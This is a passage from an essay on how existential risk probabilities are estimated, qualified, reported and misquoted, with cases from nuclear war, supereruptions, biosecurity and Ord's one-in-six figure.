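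Ord and others answer that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils hypothesis. Suppose this century's risk falls from 20% to 19%. If the risk is 20% in every later century, humanity can expect to complete 4.05 more centuries instead of 4, a gain of five years. If there is no risk after this century, the expected gain is 1% of ten million centuries, or 100,000 centuries.

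The hypothesis would save Bostrom's conclusion only if we add a claim about centuries for which nobody has any evidence. Two people can agree that the risk this century is 20% and still disagree by a factor of two million about the value of reducing it.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Context may also affect how much evidence somebody needs before making a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

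The argument can be turned into a rule. Let p be the probability that a hazard is dangerous, M the cost of wrongly calling it safe, and F the cost of a false alarm. Calling it safe has an expected cost of p × M, and calling it dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Calling it dangerous is therefore the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger is 999 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%.

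Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people weigh the consequences. Different people can then use the same finding for different decisions. A 0.1% chance that a rope will snap may be fine for tying down luggage but far too high for climbing, so a laboratory that only declared ropes "safe" or "unsafe" could not serve both customers.

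Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1% has accepted another hypothesis, that the evidence supports 0.1%. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. This answer seems right about belief, but it doesn't help much with the choices an analyst makes before arriving at a number.

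In existential risk research, the choice of assumptions can matter more than anything else. The choice between two curves changed the estimated chance of extreme warming by a factor of more than 25, and Fouchier had to assume a figure for the effect of his laboratory's cabinets and training. An analyst has to decide whether the evidence for such a choice is good enough, and it is reasonable to require stronger evidence when a mistake could lead a government to relax its safety rules.

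Jeffrey's advice still works well for the final step, since an analyst can report both curves' results instead of choosing one. But nobody can report every combination of assumptions. Whether to publish a number at all is also a yes-or-no decision of the kind Rudner had in mind.

The survey opens with Carl Sagan's 1983 remark that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less important matters. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price seems to demand the opposite, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on artificial intelligence forget this.

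Price's principle follows from the rule above, because raising M lowers the threshold. Sagan's would follow if false alarms were very harmful, for example by leading to drastic policies or making the public ignore later warnings. But the two principles mostly apply to different statements. Someone who says that a war *will* end civilisation, or that it certainly won't, needs strong evidence. Someone who says that there is a 2% chance needs reasons for thinking it is about 2%, not proof that the catastrophe will happen.

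### Figures made for a purpose

Rowe and Beard describe three purposes for a probability: to predict an event, to set priorities, and to coordinate people. A prediction should be as accurate as possible. For setting priorities, they think it may be enough to know which of two catastrophes is more probable. Coordination needs the least accuracy, because a figure can be useful if enough people accept it as a starting point.

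Their example of coordination is Hellman, who in 2011 put the risk of nuclear war at 10% over the next century. They say he used the low end of his 2008 estimate because more people would accept it. That doesn't quite fit their own summary of the 2008 estimate, in which the lowest values multiply to 0.02% a year, or 2% a century, and the highest to 0.5% a year, or 39% a century. Still, they are clear that Hellman believed the true risk was higher than the figure he published.

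Most of Nicholas Stern's readers wanted him to discount future benefits more heavily, which required a higher chance of extinction. According to Rowe and Beard, he therefore chose the highest figure he thought he could justify, about 10% by the end of the century. Stern chose a high number and Hellman a low one partly to suit their readers, but both numbers could easily end up in the same table as forecasts.

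In their work on biosecurity, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a pandemic caused by research on dangerous pathogens would have only a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. They called this a conservative guess, and it was conservative for their purpose, because a low figure made it harder to show that biosecurity deserved more money. The same figure would not be conservative in an argument that biosecurity deserves less money, because there it would make the case easier to prove.

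The purpose of an estimate can also affect which method to use. Rowe and Beard recommend consensus methods such as Delphi for raising awareness and coordinating people. But they think even a simple fault tree can give more insight into how a disaster might happen, although critics may find it easier to dismiss.

In 2018 they rated individual opinion High for its ability to handle uncertainty, but it is rated Very Low in the survey because the criterion had changed. The earlier criterion was whether a method could produce a useful result when little is known, and a person can always offer a number. The later one was whether a method measures uncertainty and corrects bias, which an unaided opinion seldom does.

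### How Decker's estimate lost its condition

In 1990 the volcanologist Robert Decker estimated that the largest class of explosive eruption occurs about once every 50,000 years. *Supereruptions as a Threat to Civilizations on Earth-like Planets* (Rampino 2002) explains that Decker gave this figure on the condition that every such eruption in the recent past left a crater that geologists have recognised. If they have missed some craters, the eruptions are more frequent.

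Rampino states the condition in the body of his article but omits it from the abstract, which gives the frequency of super-eruptions as "on average about every 50,000 years". In 2016 Phil Torres gave the same interval in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rowe and Beard could find no source for it in his article beyond a reference to the geological record. If the number came from Decker, readers had no way to learn about his condition.

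Tonn and Stiefel also used one in 50,000 a year and cited an article by Bethan Harris, who gave a 1% chance of an eruption within the next 460 to 7,200 years. That corresponds to one eruption every 46,000 to 720,000 years. One in 50,000 is close to the highest risk in that range, which is about 16 times the lowest.

Rampino mentions a further assumption that eruptions occur at random and independently of one another. He cites evidence that they may cluster when the climate changes and ice sheets grow or shrink. If they do, the average rate over a very long period would be a poor guide to the next century, even if it were exactly right.

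Beard and colleagues say many volcanologists consider Decker's estimate pessimistic. But the later analysis by Rougier and colleagues put the frequency even higher, at one super-eruption every 17,000 years. Inquirer Technology's *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought* (2017) gives the analysis's range as 5,000 to 48,000 years, whereas scientists had previously assumed 50,000 to 700,000. Decker's figure is just outside the new range, on the optimistic side. Craters that geologists missed could explain the difference, although the studies may also differ in other ways.

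The news story adds the claim that these eruptions are big enough to "erase civilization as we know it", so a reader might mistake P1, the chance of such an eruption, for the chance of a catastrophe.

### One in six

Ord qualified his estimate more than most people do. The review *Extinction of the human species* reports his caveat that his figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude. In *The Precipice*, he adds that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For his total of one in six, that gives a range of about 6% to 50%.

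Ord's estimate of one in six also includes the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow. He compared humanity's situation to heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he thinks we will remove in time. Without that allowance, his estimate would be about one in three. Comparing his one in six with someone else's business-as-usual estimate therefore makes Ord look more optimistic than he is.

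Thorstad uses Ord's estimate to criticise the case for spending on existential risk. He writes it as 16.6%, which looks far more exact than Ord intended. He cites it alongside the 19% median from the 2008 conference survey and Martin Rees's 50%, as evidence that many people think existential risk is very high. But Ord's figure includes permanent dictatorship and unrecoverable collapse, the conference figure is for extinction, and Rees was writing about the survival of our present civilisation. Thorstad acknowledges that his own model counts only extinction.

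Thorstad reconsiders Millett and Snyder-Beattie's proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing biological risk by 1% of its present level. They had ignored the chance that something else would wipe out humanity, in which case avoiding a pandemic would save fewer future lives. In his model, the benefit is roughly proportional to 1/r², where r is the total risk per century. Raising r from 1% to 20% therefore makes the same programme about 400 times less cost-effective.

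On the figures that include the one in 10,000 guess, each year of life saved costs $30 to $1,500 when r is 1%, and $12,500 to $625,000 when r is 20%. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

This is a good objection to anyone who believes the risk is very high and will stay high. It is less effective against Ord, because Thorstad applies the 20% to every future century. Ord's one in six is for the next hundred years, and he hopes the danger will then pass.

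The one in 10,000 figure also affects the result. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose it to be cautious, but here it strengthens Thorstad's case against them. If the chance were one in 100, the cost at a 20% background risk would fall to between $125 and $6,250 per year of life. Thorstad says he is keeping their inputs, so he isn't misusing them, but a reader who remembers only his conclusion might not realise that it depends on a figure chosen to make the opposite conclusion harder to reach.

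### One belief, several statements

Someone might object that this makes probability too flexible. If a volcanologist believes there is a 0.6% chance of a super-eruption this century, she should believe it whether she is talking to an insurer, a minister or schoolchildren. An estimate that changes with the audience seems meant to persuade people rather than to describe the risk.

Her belief needn't change. She can give the insurer 0.6% with a range of 0.2% to 2%, because the insurer has to set a price. She can tell a minister who is comparing natural hazards that a super-eruption is much more likely this century than the impact of an asteroid over a kilometre across, and add that she is comparing only how likely they are, not how much harm they would do. She can tell the children that it is very unlikely in their lifetimes, though nobody can rule it out. These statements differ in precision,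 but all are true if her belief is correct.

A more precise estimate isn't always clearer, either. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's fault tree gave a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% a year for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rowe and Beard warn that policy makers and journalists tend to reduce such a range to its midpoint or one of its ends. If the yearly risk stayed the same for a century, the chance of war over that period would be 0.1% using the low end, 97% using the midpoint and 99.9% using the high end.

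Other readers may conclude that they can ignore the risk because researchers know nothing about it. Rowe and Beard think such a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention. A researcher briefing a minister might therefore do better to say that nobody has been able to show that the risk is low, and give the full range only to people who will use it in a calculation.

Hellman's choice is harder to defend on these grounds. If he thought the risk was above 10% but wrote "10%", his readers would form a belief he did not share. Writing "at least 10%" would have avoided this, and people who disagreed about the true figure could still have agreed on the minimum.
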